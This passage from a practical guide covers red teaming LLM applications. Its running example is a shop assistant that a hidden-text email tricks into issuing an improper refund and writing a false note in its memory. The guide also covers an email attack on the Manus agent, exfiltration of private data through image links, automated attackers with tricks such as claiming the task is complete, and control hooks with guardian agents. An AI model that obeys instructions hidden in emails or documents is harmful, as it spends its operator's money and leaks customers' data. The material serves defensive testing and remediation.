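### Safe handling of output

Since the model may produce anything, other software should treat its output like text from an anonymous visitor. A web page should display the output without running any code in it, and a database query should take it only as a parameter. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new list, notes that the entry on improper output handling now also covers programs that automatically load outside resources mentioned in a model's output. Loading an image can send private data in its address to whoever runs the server, without the user clicking anything.

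Of the shop's systems, these tests matter most for the description writer, because it publishes straight to the website. The stub can return harmless formatting, a link to an image on a server that the testers control, and a script that would only display a message. If the test server receives a request or the message appears, the control has failed. These checks don't detect false claims in plain text, so a description that calls a toaster waterproof would pass all of them.

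### Human confirmation

A person who approves an action can use common sense that no rule contains, but only if the screen shows the right facts. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attack normally had to cause the harmful action and hide this from the user, and more than 8,000 attacks succeeded. Users could in principle check the list of tool calls, but the researchers consider these logs too long and complex to inspect effectively. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the related risk that an agent's confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action.

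The shop's approval screen should therefore show the amount, the item, the purchase date and the number of recent refunds, all taken from the tool call and the order database. It should not show a summary written by the model, because the attacker may have influenced it.

This control should be tested on staff working under normal conditions. Using the dummy payment service, the testers could mix 20 improper refunds into a batch of 400 ordinary ones and count how many of the improper ones staff approve. If staff approve six of the 20, the miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%. If every refund needs approval, tired staff will probably approve more of the bad ones. Managers should use the results to improve the screen or reduce the workload, not to discipline anyone, and staff should know that such tests happen but not when.

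### Isolation

Isolation limits what a component can reach after something has gone wrong inside it. The shop can run its attachment program in an environment without network access, as Microsoft's developers did with the video component. The sales analyst needs the same isolation because it writes and runs code.

Testers should run an ordinary script inside the environment, rather than ask the model to escape and count its refusals. The script should try to open an internal address, contact an outside website, read files in other folders and find stored passwords. Every attempt should fail, however cooperative or hostile the model is. Isolation can't stop harm through a connection the system needs. For example, the support assistant must reach the payment service, so no sandbox will prevent an improper refund.

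### Logging, alerts and rate limits

OWASP classifies logging and rate limits as measures that reduce damage without preventing it. Their value depends on timing. In TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at Salt Labs describe an attack on Manus, an AI agent connected to a Gmail account. The agent warned its owner about the malicious email only after running the attacker's code. The attack no longer works, but it shows why testers should record whether each alert comes before or after the harm, and how long a person takes to respond.

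Deterministic checks are a good source of alerts. Once the payment service rejects refunds outside the 30-day period, each rejection shows that the model attempted a refund it shouldn't have. A few may be honest mistakes, but ten in an hour from one customer are worth investigating.

Decoys work in a similar way. The shop could plant a customer record that belongs to nobody, so any lookup of it would be suspicious. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports tests by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, in which AI agents attacked an imitation corporate cloud system. The decoys raised an alert in every case.

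### The refund email against each control

The table applies each control to the hidden-text email, which posed as a staff approval and got a refund on a 60-day-old coffee grinder.

| Control | State during the test | Effect on the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming classifier | On | None; it let all 100 emails through |
| Outgoing filter | On | None; it reads the reply after the payment |
| Marking the email as untrusted | Missing | Might lower the 6% rate, but only a new test would show by how much |
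| A separate model to read emails | Missing | Would probably stop it, because the form has no field for a staff approval |
| Removing the refund tool | Tool available | Would stop it, but staff would have to issue every refund |
| Purchase date check in the payment service | Missing | Would stop it |
| One automatic refund per customer each month | Missing | Would limit the loss to $100 a month per account |
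| Safe handling of output | Not relevant | None; the harm is a payment, not a piece of text |
| Staff approval | Only above $100 | Would stop it if staff saw the purchase date and applied the policy |
| Isolation | Not relevant | None; the assistant has to reach the payment service |
| Logs | On, without alerts | Recorded it; an alert could have limited any repeats |

The purchase date check offers the most protection for the effort of any control in the table. It takes a developer perhaps a day to add and works regardless of wording or route. It would also have stopped the four later refunds that the assistant granted because of a false note in its memory, since the payment service does not read the notes.

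It wouldn't stop a fraudster who uses a ten-day-old order and claims that the grinder arrived broken. If the customer sends the goods back, the payment service could hold the refund until the warehouse has scanned the parcel. If the shop doesn't want the item back, as with a cracked kettle, a person or a program has to judge the claim, and the shop's realistic protection is the monthly limit.

When several controls could stop the same attack, the testers should switch off the earlier ones in the copy and try again. Otherwise, if a classifier blocks the test emails, the testers may not find out that a later check on the purchase date doesn't work.

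### OWASP's two lists

OWASP's current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* is the 2026 edition, but many web pages still use the 2025 numbers. Excessive agency, for example, was LLM06:2025 and is now LLM03:2026, so a finding should always include the year. The separate list for agentic applications dates from December 2025. Both lists apply to the shop's assistant. The pairings below are rough because most controls relate to several risks.

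| Control | LLM applications (2026) | Agentic applications (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and separation of text | LLM01 Prompt injection | ASI01 Agent goal hijack; ASI06 Memory and context poisoning |
| Least privilege | LLM03 Excessive agency | ASI02 Tool misuse |
| Authorisation in the receiving service | LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure; LLM03 | ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse |
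| Safe handling of output | LLM10 Improper output handling | ASI05 Unexpected code execution |
| Human confirmation | LLM03 | ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation |
| Isolation | LLM06 Unbounded consumption | ASI05 |
| Logs, alerts and rate limits | LLM06 | ASI08 Cascading failures; ASI10 Rogue agents |

The lists give a programme a common vocabulary and help the team find gaps in its testing. A team that has spent a year on prompt injection may see that it has never tested for unbounded consumption, in which cheap requests run up large computing bills. LLM07, misinformation, covers false answers credible enough to influence a decision, even when there is no attacker, so it includes the case of the customer who asks whether a cracked kettle is safe.

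The entries in the OWASP top ten are more useful than their order. For the 2026 edition, according to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These incidents made up a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a vote by practitioners made up the rest. If the ranking had used incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, and misinformation, which the voters placed near the bottom, would have been near the top.

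OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That is plausible, but the counts would look the same if few criminals had tried prompt injection yet. SC Media's sponsored article says the best-known cases are still mostly research demonstrations. It also cites a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious attempts on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. The shop can avoid this argument by ranking the risks for its own assistant, as it did with its threat model.

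Neither list contains the shop's 30-day rule, or any other fact about what a particular system should refuse to do. The refund attack also spans several entries, and a team that tests each entry separately could easily miss the chain from an email to a payment to a false note in memory. The lists don't set a pass mark either, and a supplier that says it has "tested against the OWASP Top 10" may have sent ten prompts or ten thousand.

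### The Agent Control Standard

Every team that enforces rules outside the model currently has to build its own connection between the agent and the checks. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, which would extend its guidance towards controls that work while an agent is running. The standard defines hooks, points where the software around an agent pauses before an action and requests a decision. Pillar Security, a vendor that took part in the work, explains that the hook passes on details such as the tool, its input values and the user's identity. A separate "guardian agent" can then permit, deny, change, ask about or postpone the action.

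According to Resilient Cyber, coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot already have hooks, so hooks are less new than the attempt to make one set of rules work across products. The standard is young. A July copy of the *Agent Control Standard* repository described version 0.1 as a public preview, with a sample agent that supports denying and modifying actions not planned until version 3.

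A hook guarantees only that something examines the action. If the guardian applies a fixed rule, such as the 30-day limit, testers can check it with a stub. If the guardian is another LLM that judges the action by reading the customer's email, it has the same weakness as the classifier, and testers need to measure its mistakes in the same way. In either case, they should look for actions that bypass the hook, such as a script that calls the payment service directly. They should also stop the guardian mid-refund and see whether the payment waits or goes through.

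## Getting findings fixed with development teams

Adding the purchase date check that would have stopped the shop's improper refunds would take one developer about a day, yet most serious findings about AI systems remain unfixed. The best figures come from the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), an analysis of more than 16,500 penetration tests that Cobalt carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt's testers rated 32% of their findings in AI systems as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest share for any type of test.

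### What the repair figures measure

Cobalt sells penetration tests and recommends more of them to speed up slow repairs, so it benefits from alarming numbers. It removed customers' names from the data and gave it to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, for independent analysis. But the sample contains only Cobalt's customers, so it leaves out companies that never test and those that test only with their own staff. The 32% is also a share of findings, so it would rise if testers of AI systems reported fewer minor flaws.

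The 38% is a snapshot that probably includes findings customers had only just received. Cobalt began testing LLM systems in 2022, so customers have likely had less time on average to fix its AI findings than its website findings. Cobalt gives a resolution rate of 77.3% for APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data), and the difference in time may explain part of the gap between APIs and AI systems, but hardly all of it. Cobalt also claims that two serious AI findings stay open for every one that customers fix, but its own resolution rate of 38.4% implies 1.6 open findings for every one fixed.

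Infosecurity Magazine reports that the mean time to resolve AI findings rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt has called the 36 days a median, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable, and time to resolve covers only fixed findings. Cobalt considers the rise a good sign because, it says, teams that once fixed only easy flaws have started on hard ones. This is possible if both figures are means. Suppose teams fixed 21 of 100 findings in the first year and 38 of 100 in the second. If the easiest 21 still took 19 days on average, the other 17 must have averaged 57 days to bring the overall mean to 36. But the mean could also have risen because teams became slower at fixing everything.

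Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) reports that the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings of all kinds. AI findings that get fixed therefore seem to take about as long as any others. The larger difference is in how many findings are never fixed.

Half-life is a better measure of how quickly an organisation fixes its findings than time to resolve. Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), the company's own presentation of the results, defines it as the number of days an organisation needs to fix half of its findings, including those still open. A team that fixes one easy flaw in a day and ignores nine others has a time to resolve of one day, but it never reaches its half-life. For high-risk findings of all kinds, the best tenth of organisations have a half-life of 10 days and the worst tenth have one of 249 days.

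In Cobalt's survey of 450 security professionals, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. The two groups may largely work for different companies, so the survey doesn't prove any particular executive wrong. Joe Brinkley of Cobalt told Help Net Security that a dashboard can show a healthy compliance score while engineers face a huge backlog of alerts, some of them about flaws that nobody could exploit. Executives may also consider a deadline met once someone has limited the damage, while developers are still working on the lasting repair. The shop can avoid that confusion by setting a separate deadline for each step.

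### Do continuous programmes cause faster repairs?

Cobalt calls testing "programmatic" if it is continuous, driven by risk and integrated into development. It reports that programmatic organisations resolve 45% of critical findings within three days, compared with 10% for organisations that test mainly for compliance. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) attributes the gap between fast and slow organisations to structure rather than spending.

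The comparison can't establish that continuous testing speeds up repairs. A company that already repairs software quickly has more reason to buy continuous testing, because it can use the results. The type of company may matter too. According to Cobalt's *State of Pentesting* series on individual industries, software companies resolve high-risk findings faster than any other sector. They employ many developers, and if they are also more likely to test continuously, the comparison would attribute the developers' faster repairs to the testing programme.

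Cobalt is also inconsistent about the cause. Brinkley attributes a 4.5-fold advantage in meeting deadlines to focusing on flaws that testers have shown to be exploitable, which a company could do without continuous testing. Better evidence would come from tracking the same organisations before and after they changed their approach, alongside similar ones that didn't.

### Why AI findings stay open

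Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the low resolution rate largely to flaws inside the models, which Cobalt's customers often can't repair. In SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025), he says users depend completely on the model's supplier for patches. The shop depends on its provider in the same way because it can't retrain the model.

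This explanation seems incomplete given Cobalt's own data. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) lists SQL injection as the most common finding in tests of AI systems, at 19.4% of findings of all severities. Developers have known how to fix SQL injection for decades and don't need a model supplier's help. Prompt injection was the most common finding in the 2026 figures, at 37.6%, but customers can often act on that alone too. For example, the refund email exploits the provider's model, but the shop can prevent the refund by changing its own payment service.

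If a flaw does require a new model, the organisation should report it to the provider and set a date after which it will stop waiting for a fix. Meanwhile, it can restrict what the model has access to.

Split ownership delays fixes even when they are easy. In CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026), Benny Lakunishok of the security company Zero Networks says that AI projects usually involve engineering, security, legal, procurement and business teams. The refund finding involves an assistant that customer support owns, a payment service that another team maintains, a mail classifier and a contract with an outside provider. Each team can reasonably suggest that the problem belongs to another.

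Help Net Security reports that too few staff understand both security and AI. Adrian Furtuna of Pentest-Tools.com told CSO Online that developers have an established way to fix SQL injection but often have none for prompt injection, and that this uncertainty stalls them even when they accept that the finding is severe. Testers can help by proposing a change that developers will recognise, such as "check the purchase date before paying", which is easier to act on than "make the model resist hidden instructions".

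Late testing makes all of this worse. These explanations are plausible, but most of the people who offer them sell security services, and none has measured how many open findings each cause accounts for.

### The refund finding from report to closure

The testers got two refunds from the live assistant on 19 November and reported the finding the next day. The table lists the steps that should follow, with illustrative deadlines.

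| Step | Who does it | What must exist afterwards | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | A tester, a developer of the assistant and a payments developer | An agreed severity and a search for earlier abuse | One working day |
| Ownership | The head of customer support | One named owner | The same day |
| Temporary limit | The payments developer | Staff approval for every refund | The same day |
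| Lasting fix | The payments developer | A purchase date check and a monthly limit per customer | Ten working days |
| Retest | The tester who found the flaw | New counts, including for honest customers | Three days after the fix |
| Regression test | The tester writes it; the product team runs it | A stored test that runs at each release | Before closure |
| Alert rule | The monitoring team, with the tester | An alert that has worked in a drill | Before closure |

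In triage, the three decide whether the finding is real, how serious it is and whether anyone has already exploited it. The testers' logs are better proof than a few new attempts, which could easily all fail. The payments developer searches for past refunds made without an employee's approval on orders more than 30 days old. If any turn up, the shop may also have a fraud to investigate. The false note in memory gets its own ticket, because different developers have to fix it.

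The owner of a repair should be someone who can change the part of the system that needs it, which here means the payments developer. The OWASP GenAI Security Project also recommends naming a clear owner for each AI system's risks, and at the shop that is the head of customer support. If the repair is late, the head of support has to find out why, even though the developer is writing the code.

As a temporary limit, the developer lowers the maximum automatic refund from $100 to zero, so staff must approve every refund. If the shop handles 40 refunds a day and each approval takes three minutes, this adds two hours of staff work daily, which gives customer support a reason to press for the lasting fix. The limit still needs an expiry date, because tired staff may start approving everything. Blocking the wording of the testers' email or adding another warning to the system prompt would be quicker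 and take less staff time. Neither should count as a temporary limit, though, because a fraudster can reword the email to get around it.

Under the lasting fix, if a request fails the date check or exceeds one refund a month, the payment service passes it to staff, so an honest customer with an unusual case can still get help.

### Retesting the fix

The tester who found the flaw should retest it, because the developer who wrote the fix will tend to try the cases it was designed for. The tester begins with a stub that requests refunds on day 30 and day 31, then sends the original email another 100 times. None of the emails should produce a refund. The log should still show the model requesting about six refunds and the payment service refusing each one. If the model makes no requests, something else has changed, and the emails haven't tested the new check.

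The tester then tries variations: the same instruction in the delivery field, a false note in memory, and an order that is only ten days old. The tester also submits 50 honest claims to check that customers still get the refunds they are owed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends tracking and prioritising findings, fixing them, and verifying that the fixes cause no new problems. It calls testing without this loop "performative".

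The monitoring team then gets a rule that raises an alert when the payment service refuses three refunds to one customer in a day. The tester triggers the rule and times how long a person takes to respond. The ticket changes from "limited" to "fixed" only after that drill.

### Regression tests at each release

Ren and colleagues interviewed a tester whose manager told the team to avoid attacks already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers had fixed them. A regression test checks that assumption. The shop needs two regression tests for the refund email, and they work differently.

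The first test uses the stub to request a refund on a 31-day-old order. It takes a second and costs nothing, so it can run whenever a developer changes the payment code. If the test triggers even one payment, the release is blocked.

The other test sends the real email to the real model 100 times and counts how often the model requests the forbidden refund. The payment service will refuse these requests, but a rising count would suggest that the model has become easier to mislead, including in cases that the date check doesn't cover. The shop could call for a review at 12 or more requests. If the true rate is still 6%, chance alone will produce that many in about 1.7% of runs. If a new model has raised the rate to 15%, the test will trigger a review about 84% of the time. A rise to 10% would trigger one only about 30% of the time, so a team that wants to detect smaller changes needs more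 attempts.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) lists such thresholds among the open problems of testing model updates, along with how many times to repeat a test. It proposes that the company using a model write down measurable requirements, group its tests by type of risk, and hold back any update that falls short in even one group. The grouping prevents a better average from hiding a serious decline. The shop might have separate groups for money, private data, safety advice and ordinary service, so that politer replies can't compensate for a leaked address.

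### Which changes should trigger new tests

The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after a change of provider, model version, prompt template or retrieval ranking, and after a major update to the documents. Agents also need retesting after other changes, such as the addition of a tool, which can allow an old weakness to cause a new kind of loss.

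| Change at the shop | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | Every stored attack, 100 times each, and a day of new attacks |
| A new system prompt or different search ranking | Every stored attack, 100 times each |
| A new tool or a higher spending limit | A revised threat model and a short engagement on the new powers |
| A new source of text, such as customer reviews | The classifier's coverage test and attacks through that source |
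| A large batch of new product manuals | A search for planted instructions, and the stored safety questions |
| No known change | A smaller run of the stored attacks every week |

With 20 stored attacks and three model calls per email, a full run takes 6,000 calls. The developer who makes the change starts the run, and a tester reads any result that crosses a threshold.

The weekly run is needed because a provider can change a hosted model without announcing it. Chishti and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in August 2025 that misrouted up to 16% of requests for one model without changing the interface customers used. In a small trial, they gave 25 prompts to seven Claude models. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. They interpret this as a sign of a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation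 could also explain it.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) offers firmer evidence that updates can make a model worse at particular tasks. It compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on individual requirements, such as mentioning customer support. Most results stayed stable or improved, but 22.9% got worse. Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements that weren't in the prompt. The shop's current model might pass safety questions to a person even though nobody wrote that rule down. The next version may stop doing so, and rerunning the stored questions about cracked kettles would reveal the change.

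A team also needs a way to see what an update has changed when there are too many outputs to read. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the old and new versions produce different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. If 14 of 200 stored emails get a different outcome, the drift is 7%, and someone should read those 14. Because the shop's model varies from run to run, the testers should first run the old version twice. If the two runs differ on ten emails, most of the 7% may be noise. The measure misses cases where a correct answer is replaced by a wrong one, since both count as answering, so *RADE* pairs it with correctness checks. It also recommends adding new requests to the fixed set, which helps prevent developers from tuning the system to pass the tests they know.

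### Finding and fixing in repeated rounds

At Microsoft, the AI Red Team finds risks and the product teams fix them, as they did with the outdated video component. This separation keeps testers from judging their own repairs and leaves changes to people who know the code. However, the risks remain if the product team is too busy to fix them.

Microsoft used break-fix cycles for its Phi-3 models, in which testers attack a model, developers train it to resist what the testers found, and the testers attack the new version. They repeat this until the model withstands a wide range of attacks. More than one round is needed because a fix may work poorly or create another weakness.

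The benefit of one round of retraining on discovered attacks can vary widely between models. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), researchers generated attacks, trained three models on them and attacked again. Attack success fell by 17 to 83 percentage points on a Qwen model and by 24 to 66 points on a Granite model, but by no more than three points on a Llama model. Attackers needed two to four times as many queries against the retrained Llama model, but still succeeded almost as often. A team that skipped the second round of attacks could have missed how little the success rate fell on that model.

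The choice of attacks for training matters as much as their number. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers on the same small model. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts during training, and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. The study then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's successes and tested both copies with attacks that neither had seen. Training on the attacks from PISmith, the more successful attacker, produced the weaker defence. The strongest unseen attack succeeded 47.5% of the time against that copy and 27.5% of the time against the other.

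He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once an attacker model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it tends to reword that trick thousands of times, so training on the results may fix only one weakness. Their method rewards the attacker for finding new strategies. In one set of tests, adaptive attacks on the resulting models succeeded 0% to 10% of the time, but no outside team has yet tried to break those models.

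The shop can't train its provider's model, but it can make the same mistake with its classifier. If the testers give developers 500 versions of the forged staff approval, the classifier may learn to recognise only forged approvals. Testers should sort successful attacks by the trick they use, keep one kind back for the retest, and give developers a few examples of each of the others.

### Purple teaming, embedded specialists and design review

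He and colleagues use "purple teaming" for this pairing of automated attack and training. In most organisations the term means that attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together, sharing results as they go. At the shop, a purple session might take an afternoon. A tester sends the refund email to the copy of the assistant while a developer follows the log and someone from the monitoring team watches for alerts. When the classifier misses the email, the developer changes a setting and the tester tries again. They can test a dozen versions of a fix in less time than a written report would take to reach the right person.

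Ren and colleagues found that several organisations already combined the attack and defence roles, sometimes in one person who simulated attacks and then worked out where and how to repair the system. Working this closely creates inertia, because people who build a defence together start to share the assumptions behind it. Purple sessions are therefore useful for improving a control, but someone who did not take part should run the final test that certifies it.

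An organisation can also place a security specialist in the product team. The specialist hears about a new tool when a developer first suggests it, rather than months later in a test. But a specialist who answers to the product manager is under the same pressure to launch as the rest of the team. A company with four testers and 60 AI systems also can't assign a tester to each system. It could train one developer in each product team to recognise risky changes and call the testers, and reserve specialists for the systems with the highest scores.

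Design review happens even earlier, before anyone writes code. Suppose the shop plans to let the assistant change delivery addresses. In a two-hour meeting, a tester can ask what would happen if the model sent a request to change any address on any order, and which facts the software would check first. If a tester had asked the same questions about refunds, the team would have added the purchase date check before launch, by changing a plan instead of a live service.

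A review can't replace a test, though, because nobody could have predicted from a diagram that the email would work six times in 100, or that the assistant would write a false note about the customer afterwards. With limited staff, the shop would do best to review the design of every high-scoring system, hold purple sessions on the most important controls, and save independent tests for launches and major changes.

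### Accepting the risk that remains

The date check can't stop hidden text that claims staff have confirmed a grinder bought ten days ago arrived broken. Suppose this attack works eight times in 100. The monthly limit keeps the loss to $100 per customer, and the shop adds a cap of $3,000 a day on all automatic refunds. To stop the attack completely, staff would have to approve every refund, which would take two hours a day. The head of customer support may reasonably prefer to accept the risk and document the decision in a record like this one.

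| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Hidden text obtains refunds on recent orders |
| Evidence | 8 refunds in 100 attempts on the copy |
| Largest loss | $100 per customer per month; $3,000 a day in total, or $12,000 over a four-day holiday |
| Accepted by | The head of customer support, whose budget pays for refunds |
| Advice from | The tester who found it, who may record disagreement |
| Expires | After 90 days |
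| Ends early if | The model, tools or limits change; real abuse appears; a regression run finds 15 or more refunds in 100 attempts |

The person who accepts a risk should have the authority to pay for the loss it could cause. A tester doesn't have that authority, and a developer who signs may just be the most junior person in the discussion. If the largest possible loss exceeds what the head of support may spend, the decision goes to the finance director.

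A risk acceptance needs an expiry date because the evidence comes from testing one version of the system. If a later run finds 20 refunds in 100 attempts, the shop now carries a larger risk than the head of support accepted. Renewal should require a new test and a new signature, and a second renewal should go to someone more senior, so that a three-month delay doesn't become permanent.

Cobalt's 2025 report describes organisations that leave flaws open through conscious or unconscious trade-offs. If a deadline passes without a decision, the organisation has accepted the risk without anyone signing for it. The tracking software can prevent this by sending each overdue finding to the senior contact named in the charter. Deliberate acceptance also makes the 38% figure harder to interpret, since some of the open findings may be risks that a customer chose to accept.

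The head of support can risk the shop's money, but customers haven't agreed to the risk of having their addresses leaked. A budget holder shouldn't be able to accept a realistic chance of physical harm to someone else, however small the expected cost to the company. The shop should switch off the order lookup until it checks who is asking, and have staff answer questions about orders in the meantime.

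## Judging whether the programme works

A manager who pays for four testers will eventually ask whether the company's AI systems are safer than they were a year ago. Many of the numbers that testing produces depend as much on what the testers chose to do as on how safe the systems are.

### Measures worth reporting

The share of high-risk systems tested shows gaps in the team's testing. Suppose 15 of a company's 60 systems score 6 or more under the ranking rule, and the team has tested 12 of them in the past year. If three of those 12 have since switched to a new model, only nine tests still apply to the system in use, so the share is 60%, not 80%. The share will also fall whenever someone discovers an unapproved system with a high score. Managers shouldn't treat that drop as a failure, because doing so would give staff a reason to stop looking for unapproved systems.

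Time to a verified fix runs from the day the testers report a finding to the day the fix passes a retest. It should account for findings that are still open, as Cobalt's half-life does.

A repeat finding is a weakness that returns after a fix, or appears in a second system after the company has fixed it in the first. Suppose the shop builds another assistant to change delivery addresses, and its developers let the model supply the customer's identity. The shop already learned not to do this with the order lookup, so the lesson hasn't reached the new team. Testers should count repeats by route and consequence, not by wording.

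For every real incident and every valid report from an outsider, the team should also find out why testing didn't prevent the problem. Perhaps nobody tested the system, the test left out that route, nobody fixed the weakness the testers found, or the fix didn't work. These causes need different remedies, from a better inventory to more developer time. A low number of incidents is reassuring only if the company would notice one. During the six weeks before Meta discovered the Instagram takeovers, it would have known of no incidents involving that tool.

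### Estimating what the testers overlook

Incidents are too rare and come too late to be the only check on the testers. A developer can also plant ten known weaknesses in a copy of the system and count how many the testers find. If they find seven, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from about 40% to 89%. That interval is too wide to compare two testers, but the three missed weaknesses may reveal a gap in their method.

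Another way to estimate how many weaknesses testers have missed is to have two pairs examine the same system separately. Suppose the first pair finds 12 weaknesses, the second finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The first pair found six of the second pair's ten, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the weaknesses, the total is 12/0.6 = 20. The two pairs together have found 16 different ones, so about four remain to be found.

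Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the pairs work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. But both pairs will find the obvious flaws, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. The number of undiscovered weaknesses is therefore probably higher than four.

### An improving average and a growing risk

The table shows two quarters of invented test results for the shop's assistant. The refund attacks use recent orders, so the purchase date check can't stop them. People confirmed every verdict on safety advice.

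| Test | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Making the assistant talk like a pirate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Obtaining an improper refund | 40 of 500 (8%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |
| Unsafe advice about a damaged appliance | 5 of 500 (1%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| All tests | 245 of 1,500 (16.3%) | 155 of 1,500 (10.3%) |
| Findings recorded | 13 | 4 |

Refund attacks now work twice as often and unsafe advice is five times as common, even though the average success rate fell by six percentage points and the number of findings fell by more than two-thirds. A manager who saw only the last two rows would think the product had improved. With 500 attempts each, chance is unlikely to explain either increase. If 1,000 customers a year ask questions like those in the test, the number who get unsafe advice has risen from about 10 to about 50.

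The average improved because the developers made the assistant much better at refusing to talk like a pirate, which hardly matters. The number of findings fell because the testers recorded 11 wordings of the pirate attack as separate findings in the first quarter and only two in the second. A count can also rise for good reasons, such as a more skilled tester or a newly discovered system.

The team should report each kind of harm separately and use the same test every quarter. It should list new attacks in a separate row until it has two quarters of results for them. The total number of attempts gives some indication of cost but very little of safety.

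### Growing from outside tests to a standing team

Few organisations need a full programme at once, and some never will. The stages below put each activity after the things it depends on.

| Stage | What the organisation does | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional outside tests | Buys an assessment before an important launch | A list of its AI systems, an owner for the one under test, permission from the model provider, and developers with time for repairs |
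| A trained employee | Has a member of the security staff work alongside the vendor and repeat the important tests | A test copy of the system, complete logs, and exact records of versions |
| Release tests | Runs stored attacks before each change goes live | Agreed thresholds, someone to read the results, and authority to hold back a release |
| A standing team | Chooses its own targets, invents new attacks and reviews designs | A charter, a steady supply of high-risk systems, and a record of fixing what earlier tests found |

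An organisation that hires an offensive security team before its developers can keep up with repairs will mainly get a longer list of open findings. Release tests that cannot block a release have a similar problem, because developers soon learn that a failed test changes nothing.

The cost of outside testing gives a rough idea of when a standing team makes sense. If four testers cost $200,000 each a year, including equipment and management, the team costs $800,000. The same money would buy eight comparable outside assessments at $100,000 each, a price within the range Forrester gives. A team that completes 17 engagements a year is much cheaper than buying them, provided the company has 17 systems or major changes worth testing. The shop has three AI systems and should probably limit itself to release tests, plus an outside assessment when it adds a powerful new tool.

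### Is red teaming security theatre?

Security theatre means measures that reassure people without making them safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that AI red teaming comes close to this when people present it as the answer to every risk. They criticise the definition of red teaming in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, for leaving open which flaws testers should look for, who should take part and what should happen to the results.

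A study of six exercises, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, found no common standard. Some organisations tested once, while others used early results to choose what to examine next. Some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untried. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, although one organisation released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks.

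The six cases came from public reports and news stories, so they reveal little about what companies did in private. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies' private red teaming may be effective, and object mainly to vague public claims. Practitioners have since supplied much of the missing detail. OWASP and the Japan AI Safety Institute have published step-by-step methods, and Microsoft's testers describe their operations by actor, weakness and impact. Anusha Sinha, one of the critics, later led the Carnegie Mellon position paper that recommends building on the established practices of cyber red teams.

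A programme that defines success before each test and retests every repair avoids most of this criticism. Feffer and colleagues also list questions to ask before, during and after an exercise. Checked against these questions, the shop's sample finding covers the version under test, the testers' access and the definition of success, but omits who the testers were, what blind spots they might share and what the work cost. The engagement report should include these details.

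### Neglect of the wider system

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that practitioners concentrate on models and neglect the systems and societies around them. It proposes red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the start, testers would ask whether the problem needs AI. The shop might have found that a web form with fixed rules could handle most refunds. At retirement, they would ask what happens to leftover data, such as the assistant's notes on the shop's customers.

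Practitioners have a good answer to the first half of the complaint. Microsoft's testers also insist on testing whole systems, and they did so when they found the outdated video component. The shop's team likewise followed text from delivery instructions to the model and tested the payment service separately. Testing at every stage is harder, because most teams still spend most of their time on products already built.

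Social effects are harder to test for. Suppose the assistant grants 95% of valid claims in fluent English but only 80% of equally valid claims from people who write English as a second language. No attacker is involved and no security control has failed, so an ordinary security test would miss the difference. The testers could find it with pairs of emails that differ only in their English. But they couldn't learn in three weeks whether some customers have stopped complaining because they expect a machine to refuse them. Longer customer research might answer that question, but a security team shouldn't promise to answer it.

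The proposal borrows heavily from cybersecurity, and the paper also acknowledges that methods from that field may not transfer well to systems that behave unpredictably and depend so much on their social setting.

### Who decides what counts as harm

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from the research institute Data & Society, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask who gets to define a model's bad behaviour and whose interests the testing protects. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. Participants could test only systems that companies had already built, and had no say in their design. The researchers still think the events help people learn to use AI while staying alert to its failures.

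Their criticism isn't fully independent of the previous one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* has three authors, two of whom are affiliated with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a partner in the Data & Society report.

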